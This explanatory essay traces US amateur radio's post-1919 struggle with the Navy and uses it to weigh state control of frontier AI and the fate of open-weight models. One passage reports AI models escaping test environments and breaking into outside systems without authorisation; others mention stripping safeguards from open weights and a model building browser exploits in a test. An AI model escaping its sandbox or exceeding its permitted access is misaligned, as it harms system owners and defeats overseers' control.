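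The Navy would very likely have failed to get its monopoly in 1919 even if no amateur had written to Congress. The committee was angry about the purchases, the companies were fighting for their business, and the session was nearly over. If the members had wanted to pass the bill anyway, they could have satisfied most amateurs by adopting Todd's amendment. The amended bill would have given the League what it asked for while still giving the Navy the commercial stations.

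## When did amateurs get back on the air, and what had they won?

The House committee tabled the monopoly bill in January 1919, but amateurs were still barred from the air. President Wilson had closed their stations under his wartime powers, which outlasted the armistice because the United States was still formally at war with Germany. Amateurs had to wait for Wilson or the Navy to reopen the stations, or for Congress to pass a law requiring it.

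The Navy lifted its ban on receiving before its ban on transmitting. On Saturday, 12 April, word spread by telegraph that amateurs could use their receivers again from the 15th. The official letter, which Gernsback printed, cited the authority of the Acting Secretary of the Navy, the future president Franklin Roosevelt, who was standing in for Daniels. It allowed amateurs, schools, jewellers and manufacturers to use their receivers, but not stations that regularly took in commercial messages. Transmitters had to stay silent until the President proclaimed a state of peace.

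The news caught everyone unprepared, including the manufacturers. In June, QST's humorist, The Old Man, reported that his local electrical shop was sending to Chicago for more soldering paste every ten minutes. By 1 May, J. O. Smith, the League's traffic manager, had used two long wires and a three-tube receiver on Long Island to pick up 15 long-wave stations, including Rome, Pearl Harbor and Nauen in Germany. Two engineers in the Bronx had got into trouble for logging the Nauen station during the war.

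### Rebuilding the League

The ARRL had $33 in its treasury that spring and thought it needed about $7,500. Of this, $4,700 was to buy the magazine QST from its owner, Clarence Tuska, and to settle unpaid printing bills from 1917. The rest would help pay for an office and a salaried secretary. Dues could not cover all this, because they were only $2 a year, including the magazine. Even 3,000 members, roughly the League's pre-war strength, would have brought in only $6,000.

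The directors decided to borrow from the members. At a meeting in New York on 29 March, eleven of the League's leaders gave $100 to print an eight-page bulletin announcing the plan. QST explained in June that members could lend from $1 to $200 by buying bonds, which paid 5 per cent interest and which the League would repay within two years. By October the League had stopped advertising the bonds. It had not raised the full amount, but it had enough to keep the magazine going.

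QST had returned in June under a new editor, Kenneth Warner, an Illinois amateur who had taught radio in the Army. Smith split the country into six divisions, each with a manager and district superintendents, and asked them to bring local clubs into the League. The main purpose was to relay messages, but he also wanted an organisation strong enough to resist any future attempt to restrict amateurs. The League was soon campaigning against the Navy again.

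### The August reopening that did not happen

The Navy planned to lift the transmitting ban on 1 August, then cancelled the plan and told amateurs to wait until the President proclaimed peace. QST pointed out in its August issue that the Navy's wartime control would end then anyway, so the Navy was offering to let amateurs transmit only when it could no longer stop them.

The League sent a delegation to Washington to find out what had happened. Roosevelt told them that Daniels, who was in Hawaii, had personally disapproved the reopening order, but that he himself did not know why. According to the September issue of QST (1919), Roosevelt said the Navy would release amateurs "as soon as Mr. Daniels would permit it" and promised to send Daniels a radio message at once. But Roosevelt had also written to a senator that the department would wait for the proclamation of peace, which would have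 been unnecessary if Daniels could permit transmitting whenever he liked.

QST also reported an unconfirmed rumour that the Navy had discovered at the last moment that its wartime orders did not allow it to hand back control early. The rumour is hard to believe, because the Navy had lifted the receiving ban in April under the same orders.

Amateurs would probably not have had to wait for formal peace, which was delayed when the Senate rejected the peace treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. Congress did not declare the war with Germany over until July 1921. Howeth records that on 11 July 1919 Wilson approved the return of commercial stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. The government's Monthly Catalog entry for the executive order, *Radio stations*, adds that the order also removed the remaining restrictions on other stations. (The entry gives the date of return as 29 February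 1919, but 1919 was not a leap year, so it must mean 1920.) So the League was probably fighting over a delay of about seven months, from August to the end of February. Amateurs would have missed most of the winter, the best season for long-distance work.

### Daniels asks again

While amateurs waited, Daniels sent Congress his two letters about the future of radio. The first, dated 19 July, enclosed the bill to let naval stations carry commercial messages. The second, dated 24 July, asked for the Navy monopoly of ship-to-shore and overseas radio. Its other requests, according to Howeth, included a study of radio's problems and authority for the President to reserve bands of wavelengths for different services.

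In the letter, he asked for less than he had in December. He did not seek a monopoly of radio inside the country, and he proposed that the Navy help American companies sell equipment, build stations abroad and use government patents. But ships and overseas messages were the main commercial uses of radio at the time, so private operators would have had little business left.

The letter did not mention amateurs. Navy officials told the League's delegation that they had not considered amateurs when drafting it and were surprised that anyone was alarmed. The delegates replied that the Navy had tried to eliminate amateurs once before, and that its postponement of the August reopening had made them more suspicious. They wanted any new law to define the amateur's status so that it would not depend on one official's discretion. The office of the Director of Naval Communications invited the League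 to suggest how the law should do this.

QST's editors suspected that the Navy was keeping amateurs off the air while it pushed a bill in Congress. The Navy denied this, and the editors admitted that they had found no connection. They came to see the reopening of amateur radio as a separate question from a Navy monopoly of commercial radio, and told members to press Congress to let amateurs back on the air.

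Congress passed no law after Daniels's second letter, but Howeth goes too far in writing that no action followed it. A Senate subcommittee under Miles Poindexter asked the Navy for a draft bill, and the Navy supplied one on 28 August. According to the October issue of QST (1919), the bill would have repealed the Radio Act of 1912, but it expressly provided for amateur stations and left licensing with the Department of Commerce. A technical committee, with one member from each government department, would have set the wavelengths, power, purity of signal and operating procedure for every class of station. The committee would have met in private and had no power to hold public hearings.

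The draft therefore gave amateurs the recognition they had asked for, but little security. The 1912 Act had written the limits on wavelength and power into law, so officials could not tighten them without going back to Congress. Under the draft, a committee could have allowed amateur stations but assigned them wavelengths on which they could hardly reach anyone. QST called this "small assurance for the continuance of amateur radio", and that seems fair. The committee could also have been more generous than the old law, whose fixed limits suited a fast-changing technology badly, but it would have included a member from the Navy and none from the amateurs.

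### How the transmitting ban ended

QST titled its October editorial "Daniels Only Knows". Everyone the League asked in Washington had referred it to Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, and everyone had a different guess about his reasons for keeping the restrictions. The League had found an ally in William Greene of Massachusetts, who now chaired the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries and was one of the Republicans who had attacked Daniels over the station purchases. Greene introduced a resolution asking Daniels to explain, as far as public safety allowed, why the restrictions remained. When that produced nothing, he introduced a joint resolution, H.J. Res. 217, directing Daniels to remove them.

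The Navy gave way soon afterwards. The news reached Hartford as the October issue was about to be mailed, and Warner telephoned the printer to make room for an extra sheet. The sheet announced that the ban had been lifted and credited the ARRL with getting it lifted.

The ban ended on 1 October 1919. White's *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)* gives that date, and the Commerce Department's *Service Bulletin Index 1920 1931* lists the removal of the restrictions under October. Some later histories, such as *The Wayback Machine*, put it in November, perhaps because QST published its first full account in that month's issue, although the issue describes the news as arriving a month earlier.

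The League had a better claim to this success than to the defeat of the monopoly bill. American Marconi and the other companies had led the fight against the bill, but they had less at stake in the amateur ban and did not get their own stations back for another five months. The timing also supports the League's claim, since the Navy had refused to act all summer and reversed itself within about a month of Greene taking up the case. Smith overstated this when he wrote in the November issue of QST (1919) that Congress had forced the Navy to act. A joint resolution had to pass both houses and go to the President, and QST's own account says only that Greene introduced this one, so the threat of a resolution seems to have been enough.

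Daniels had another reason to keep Greene happy. On 7 and 9 October Greene's House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries held hearings, published as *Radio Communication* (1919), on whether to open the Navy's stations to public business. Daniels had asked for this in July. Ignoring the chairman while asking his committee for a favour would have been awkward, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced Daniels.

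### New licences and old limits

On the first night, Charles Service, manager of the League's Atlantic division, listened until late and heard only five stations, all local. Many amateurs had not yet rebuilt their sets, and all their pre-war licences had expired.

To get a new licence, an amateur had to pass a harder test. According to its Radio Service Bulletin, the Commerce Department had raised the required code speed from five words a minute to ten on 20 December 1918, the day after the hearings on the monopoly bill ended. Lieutenant Cooper had wanted 15, so the civilian department had moved partway towards the Navy's position without any new law. Amateurs within 40 miles of Boston had to take the test in person at the Custom House. The department was so short of clerks that inspectors could give successful applicants their call letters and let them start before the licence arrived.

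The station also had to meet the old limits. QST warned readers not to apply with an aerial longer than 120 feet, measured from its far end to the ground connection. An earthed wire naturally resonates at a wavelength about four times its length, so 120 feet gives nearly 150 metres. The coil that fed the aerial raised the wavelength further, and a longer wire would have taken it over the 200-metre limit.

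Amateurs working at 200 metres could not make good use of the full kilowatt they were allowed. A spark set tuned to that wavelength needed a small condenser, which could store only a little energy for each spark. QST estimated that an efficient set could use no more than about 700 watts and called the legal limit "ludicrous". A special licence for 425 metres allowed a larger condenser and more power, but the department planned to issue few of them, and QST advised members east of the Mississippi to do without.

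To avoid giving the Navy a new grievance, QST told readers "on your life" not to interfere with commercial or government stations, and explained how they might do so by accident. A spark transmitter had two tuned circuits, one containing the spark gap and the other the aerial. If the owner coupled them too closely, energy passed back and forth between them and the set radiated on two wavelengths, one below 200 metres and one above. The longer one might fall on 600 metres, which ships used. QST asked members to act as deputy inspectors and report neighbours who refused to correct their sets. Gernsback had gone further in June, offering to print offenders' names in his magazine. The amateurs had escaped Navy control, but their leaders were now trying to impose some of the discipline the Navy had wanted.

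### RCA and the ban on entertainment

Commercial radio went to RCA, the private company that the Navy had encouraged General Electric to set up in place of American Marconi. Howeth notes that Daniels, in his last annual report, for 1920, still thought radio should be a monopoly, in private hands if the government could not have it. Amateurs had not saved an open market in radio, and most had not been trying to. Concentrated ownership did affect them, because a few companies controlled the patents on vacuum tubes. In September 1919 American Marconi advertised its tube in QST as the only one "which may be sold to amateurs". RCA also took over the National Amateur Wireless Association from Marconi. J. Andrew White, who ran the association, thought RCA could use it to dominate amateur radio, but the company lost interest and let it lapse within a few years.

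Amateurs did lose an important freedom, the right to broadcast to the public. United States Early Radio History notes that at first any station could send out programmes for the public, and a number of amateurs did. In Cleveland, the local radio association organised a weekly series of amateur broadcasts from May 1921. From 1 December 1921, the Commerce Department confined broadcasting to stations with a type of commercial licence and gave them two wavelengths, 360 and 485 metres. In January 1922 it "temporarily" banned amateurs from broadcasting entertainment, and the Cleveland series ended in February. The association's president complained that the rule seemed to be aimed at amateurs, while the local representative of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, said it would raise standards.

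The department considered letting amateurs broadcast on 175, 200 or 225 metres, but White records that the new rules never appeared and the ban became permanent. There was a reasonable case for the ban, since many amateur programmes were poor and even QST published concerns about their quality. An amateur could still get a broadcasting licence, as 17-year-old James Slusser of Indiana did in 1925 with money saved from delivering newspapers.

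The ban also shows that the League had overestimated the 1912 Act's protections. In 1919 it had opposed the Navy's draft because the draft would have let officials restrict amateurs without asking Congress. Two years later the Commerce Department, which amateurs regarded as their friend, did that. The Act limited officials' control over an amateur's wavelength and power, but it gave him no right to choose what he sent.

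Soon millions of people were listening to programmes, and "amateur" came to mean only someone with a licence to transmit. People who only listened still needed no licence, a freedom Gernsback had defended against the Navy's amendment.

### The Navy's change of approach and the short waves

The Navy began to court amateurs before it let them transmit. In August 1919 its Great Lakes station started sending nightly messages for code practice, and the League persuaded the Navy to offer the same service in the East. From 5 October a New York station sent coded items of amateur news at about 9.45 each evening. To get the key to the code, an amateur had to write to the Navy, giving his age, education, military service, receiving speed and transmitter power. QST said the Navy now saw amateurs as "an invaluable source of skilled operators", and these letters would have given it a useful list of possible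 recruits. This was close to Cooper's view in 1918 that an amateur's real function was to prepare for a national emergency, but the Navy now had to attract amateurs because it had no power to license them.

Amateurs were also causing less interference as they replaced their spark sets with vacuum-tube transmitters. A tube's continuous wave used a much narrower range of wavelengths than a spark, so more stations could work close together. Smith wrote in QST in June 1919 that a continuous wave would also be two or three times as effective at a distance for the same aerial current. Better equipment weakened the Navy's strongest complaint against amateurs without any change in who owned the stations.

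The range of amateur stations grew greatly. R. H. G. Mathews of Chicago could reach four miles when he started and nearly 3,000 nine years later, in 1921. That November the League sent Paul Godley, who had spoken for the Radio Club of America at the 1918 hearings, to Scotland to listen for American amateurs. *What is an Amateur?* (2013), a history of the hobby, records that British amateurs heard many stations from the north-eastern United States during these tests. Listeners in Holland and on a ship docked at Hamburg also heard one of them, 1BCG.

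Amateurs then moved to still shorter wavelengths, which worked far better over long distances than anyone had expected in 1912. The upper atmosphere reflects these waves back to earth, so even a weak signal can travel thousands of miles. By 1925, according to White, a 15-year-old named Arthur Collins was talking to much of the world on a homemade short-wave set.

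## What would state control of frontier AI mean for people who run models themselves?

By December 1918 the Navy was willing to let amateurs carry on under licence even if it took over commercial radio permanently. It could allow this because it needed neither the amateurs' stations nor their wavelengths. A government that took control of frontier AI would face a similar choice about people who download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. It could take over the leading companies and ignore these people, or it could decide that the takeover would not work unless it restricted them too.

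The effects would depend largely on the form of control. State consolidation, meaning putting frontier AI under a government's ownership or exclusive direction, could happen through public ownership, government shareholdings, orders to private laboratories, or licences for training large models.

### Public ownership

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders make a conditional case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). (Senator Bernie Sanders has a different plan.) The journalist Spencer Ackerman also argued for nationalisation in 2026.

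Schneier and his co-author think investors may well give up on the two companies. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and open-source and Chinese competitors give away models only a few months behind. If the companies collapse, the two writers say, the government should split each one in two. Research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, which Congress would oversee, and the data centres would become utilities, like water or electricity. Staff would get civil service pay.

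This plan does not need to restrict open-weight models. It might help the people who run them, since the essay calls for public models to be "open, transparent and responsive", and a public laboratory could publish its weights. But a utility that charged for AI would face the same competition from free models that the essay predicts will ruin the companies. The government would have to use taxes to cover the losses or find a way to limit the competition. Amateurs never posed this problem for the Navy, because they carried no paid messages.

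Investors had not given up by the autumn. In late September, Anthropic was laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Government shares in the companies

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed in June that the government take a half stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. The stock would carry board seats and votes, according to Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) shared the senator's worry about the power of a few billionaires but preferred to tax the companies' energy use and have the government build its own AI.

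President Trump was sympathetic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opens with his remark that he and the senator had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick described this kind of deal as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also opposed the senator's bill, though Ma (2026) reports that he admitted the idea appealed even to conservatives. Fortune (2026) objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year is really a bailout.

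A 5 per cent stake would give the government some money but little formal control. Half the votes and half the board seats would let it influence what a company builds and whether the company publishes the weights. The government could then cut off part of the supply of new open models without banning anything.

Neither stake would give the government power over a model that someone else had published, but either would give it a reason to want that power. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the March valuation, and free models that took OpenAI's customers would reduce that value. The government would own shares in some AI developers while making rules for all of them. American Marconi complained of a similar conflict of interest in 1917 over H.R. 19350, which would have let the government set the companies' rates while the Navy competed with them.

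### Orders to private laboratories

A government can also direct a company without owning any of it. *What AI nationalization could really look like* calls this "soft nationalization" and notes that it would be easier and cheaper for Washington than a takeover. Early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

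On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond warnings and told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had just released both models. Fable 5 was widely available and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 was a version for vetted groups with some of the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

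According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned that users might get round the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether using a model on a company's own servers counts as an export. The order even affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos (Nextgov/FCW, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Commerce soon let about 100 organisations use Mythos again. After Anthropic added safeguards, Commerce lifted the controls on both models but reserved the right to reimpose them.

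Closing the amateur stations in 1917 took thousands of letters and house-to-house searches. In 2026 a single letter to one company cut off every customer, because the models ran on that company's servers. People running open-weight models at home were unaffected. Khawam explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so an order to the developer cannot disable copies already downloaded. Such an order could still stop the developer from publishing the next model.

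### Licences to train models

Under a licensing system, laboratories would stay private but would need permission to train a large model. This would amount to state consolidation only if the government licensed a single laboratory, or a few that it directed.

Licensing is nevertheless the form most likely to affect open-weight developers, because a rule about training applies to anyone who trains a model, whether or not they plan to publish it. If the rule covered only very large training runs, people who run existing models would not need a licence, just as listeners did not need one under the Radio Act of 1912. But few hobbyists could train such a large model, so they would depend on the government to license somebody willing to publish one. They might not notice any difference at first, because their old models would keep working, but those models would fall behind the ones built by licensed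 laboratories.

American law might limit such a system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing of them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The amateurs had a similar worry about procedure in 1919, when the Navy's draft bill would have let a committee set their wavelengths and power in private.

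### What the US government requires now

Current federal policy on frontier AI is mostly voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit system for developing or publishing models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, so the administration will clearly use compulsion when it finds an older power that seems to fit.

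The US government's review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is current policy's closest equivalent to the amateur exemption of 1918, though companies that publish open weights benefit from it as much as hobbyists do.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

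- A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new legal requirements but mentions that laws might follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it places no obligations on someone running a model at home.

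The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Two other measures would restrict the government's use of Chinese models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). One bill would bar the federal government from using them or buying software built on them, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. The Senate text also covers "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning a Chinese model or training on its outputs. An American hobbyist could still use such a model, but a programmer could not sell the Pentagon a product built on it.

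The Commerce Department does have a binding new rule, but it concerns hardware. Johnson (2026) reported in November, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, that the rule restricts sales of AI chips to some foreign data centres.

None of these measures, in force or proposed, would forbid private Americans from publishing or running open weights. Zhou found no broad ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. Companies including Nvidia and Meta had campaigned in July against "premature restrictions" on open weights (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

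### The case for control

Supporters of state control worry about misuse, AI that escapes human control, and the power of AI companies. These worries lead to different conclusions about open weights.

A model that finds software flaws for a network's defenders can also find them for attackers. The accord also lists biological and chemical threats. A company has some incentive to prevent such attacks, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a very large one, and it is under pressure to release models before its rivals do. This is a standard argument for government intervention, and a good one if the danger is real. Anthropic evidently thinks it is. According to Basu, the company warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

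The evidence on loss of control is more recent. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside computer systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, it is probably the best argument against leaving companies to police themselves, because even internal warnings did not prevent the hacking. An older essay republished by Portside described a much worse scenario, in which runaway AI disrupts power, food, water and financial markets, and called on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI".

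The argument about private power does not depend on any accident. Schneier and his co-author point out that OpenAI and Anthropic were started by people who feared what large corporations would do with AI, and that both became large corporations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) But in remarks quoted by Futurism, he said nationalisation did not seem "super likely" on the current path.

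People who worry mainly about private power should welcome open-weight models, which offer an alternative to the companies, but those more concerned about misuse should be uneasy about them. A government that took over every American laboratory to prevent cyberattacks would still have to deal with models that anyone can download, and Nextgov/FCW reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of the big American laboratories' models. The government would have a strong reason to restrict open weights but limited means of doing so, since it could not stop foreign developers from publishing them.

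The comparison with radio is weak here. The Navy could exempt amateurs because limits on wavelength and power kept them out of its way. A government could similarly exempt models below a certain level of ability, but open models are only a few months behind the frontier. A limit fixed at today's level would soon ban ordinary open models, while raising it as the frontier advanced would exempt models that the government had considered dangerous a few months earlier.

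### The case against control

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as shares and partnerships. He thinks broad taxes or general regulations could deal with the concerns behind both kinds of nationalisation.

Thierer's most persuasive argument is about the abuse of state power. The Trump administration used its special share in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, has threatened to revoke licences over news coverage and late-night jokes. Officials with similar influence over AI companies could pressure them over what their models tell people. The steel case is especially relevant to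 the proposals for public stakes because it shows that a government can overrule a company on an ordinary business decision without owning most of it. The June order to Anthropic also gives Thierer's argument some support. Even if the security concern was sound, officials shut down two products worldwide and, by the company's account, did not properly explain why.

Thierer also argues that government control would slow progress because officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to back, and would tend to protect the firms they already knew. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. Kahn later helped abolish the agency that had set American airlines' routes and prices. Schneier and his co-author reply that public laboratories have produced major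 advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. The wartime work on vacuum tubes partly supports both sides, since the military paid for it and private manufacturers did much of it.

Some supporters of state control would not mind slower progress. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and people who fear losing control of AI may welcome a delay. Thierer replies that the United States would fall behind other countries, which is a serious concern if they don't slow down too. He says very little about misuse or runaway systems, so his essay is a stronger argument against the senator's plan than against state control for the sake of safety.

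Opponents can also point to the loss of outside scrutiny. The framework for reviewing frontier models is confidential, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Schneier and his co-author expect public ownership to make AI more transparent, but that would depend on Congress, and governments have often kept powerful technology secret. In 2023 the two conceded that the US government is "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). If the best models were moved into a secret programme, independent researchers could examine only open-weight models in detail, which is a good reason to leave those models alone under any form of state control.

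### How the harms compare

The Navy's complaints about jamming and false distress calls were based on real incidents. At worst, an amateur who drowned out a distress call could have cost the lives of everyone on a ship. But his signal had a limited range, and the interference ended when he stopped transmitting. The wartime fear that listeners would leak naval messages to Germany was more speculative, yet it was largely why the government banned every receiver in the country.

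The harms from AI so far are much smaller than the ones people fear. The incidents the companies disclosed were intrusions into computer systems. The feared attack or accident could hit many systems in many countries at once, and if it involved open weights, nobody could recall the copies. Congress could regulate amateurs lightly in 1912 and see how it went, because each failure would be small and easy to correct. It might not get a second chance with AI, which is a real argument for acting before there is proof.

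But a government acting on a forecast can easily go too far, as the ban on receivers suggests, so outsiders need to be able to check its reasoning. In 1919 Gernsback could print the amendment on amateur stations and attack it paragraph by paragraph. The White House had not published the framework for reviewing frontier models when Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump in September 2026, so nobody could do the same with it.

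## Could hobbyists keep frontier AI going without the large companies?

If a government took over the leading AI companies, hobbyists could still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded and adapt them to new purposes. Training a new model as good as the best ones is a much bigger job, and no volunteer project has come close to doing it.

### Running a model

Running a trained model, known as inference, produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, which a good graphics card can do in a fraction of a second. Memory is usually the tighter limit, because the parameters have to fit on the card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. A model with 40 billion parameters takes 80 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Users can round each parameter to half a byte, usually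 with a small loss of quality, which reduces the model to 20 gigabytes and lets it fit on the card.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that anyone with such a card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The chart behind this estimate, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, limits the card to models of up to 40 billion parameters. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

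The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier but far too big for one card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s. Those would have cost about $110,000 at the 2025 price. A club might be able to afford that, and people can rent similar hardware from a cloud company, but very few have it at home.

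How far these large models trail depends on the test. From January to May 2026 the lag averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across 17 standard tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. This suggests that some developers tune their open models to the public questions.

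Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also make it look smaller than it is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could tell how long an open model would take to reach that score.

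Even so, a model that trails by half a year is very capable, and people cut off from the companies' servers would still have one. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

### Adapting a model

Most adaptation is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples. It takes relatively little computing power because the model has already learned most of what it needs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Covenant AI, a company that trains models over the internet, used 14.8 billion tokens to turn its 72-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, little more than 1 per cent of the 1.1 trillion used in the original training. Users can also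 modify an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, which is one reason governments worry about such models being published.

Reinforcement learning is a more demanding way to adapt a model. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which scattered computers can do using copies of the model that are a few steps out of date. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the largest such project, INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the parameters.

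So hobbyists could go on improving the models they had, but they would need good ones to start from. Nous Research, a company that wants to "open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence", had already trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience over the internet. But it announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would train its Hermes 4 chatbot starting from a 36-billion-parameter model made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance's model was a sensible choice because it was already good at reasoning and using tools.

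### How training over the internet works

Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The computers process a batch of text, predict each next token, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. They repeat this many thousands of times. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Researchers call this total the training compute.

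In a data centre, thousands of chips share each batch and must all have the same new parameters before they start the next. They exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way at typical home upload speeds would take 5,000 years, because each of its 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

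The main solution is for each site to work alone for longer and share its results less often. In Covenant AI's version, every site starts a round with the same copy of the model. It trains that copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, and then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find the total change. The sites exchange these changes, average them and apply the average, so that they all start the next round with the same model again. If θ is the shared model and θᵣ is the copy at site r after its 30 steps, then:

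new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

Covenant AI set α to 1 for most of the run, so during that time the new model was the average of the sites' copies, ignoring compression.

The sites also compressed what they sent. They divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, rounded the 64 largest in each block to two bits, and sent only those. They saved most of what they left out and added it to the next round's changes, so little information was permanently lost. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were training about 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run that shared updates every 100 steps with less compression, the chips were training about 82 per cent of the time, with a much smaller model.

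Sharing less often makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single data centre to get the same result.

### Who supplied the computers

Most of the big "decentralised" training runs used data-centre chips, although reports can give the impression of thousands of people lending their gaming PCs. In Covenant AI's scheme each site had to hold the whole model, so the company expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s. Anyone with that equipment could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did, with up to 20 contributing to each round. They earned rewards through a blockchain, so they were not unpaid amateurs.

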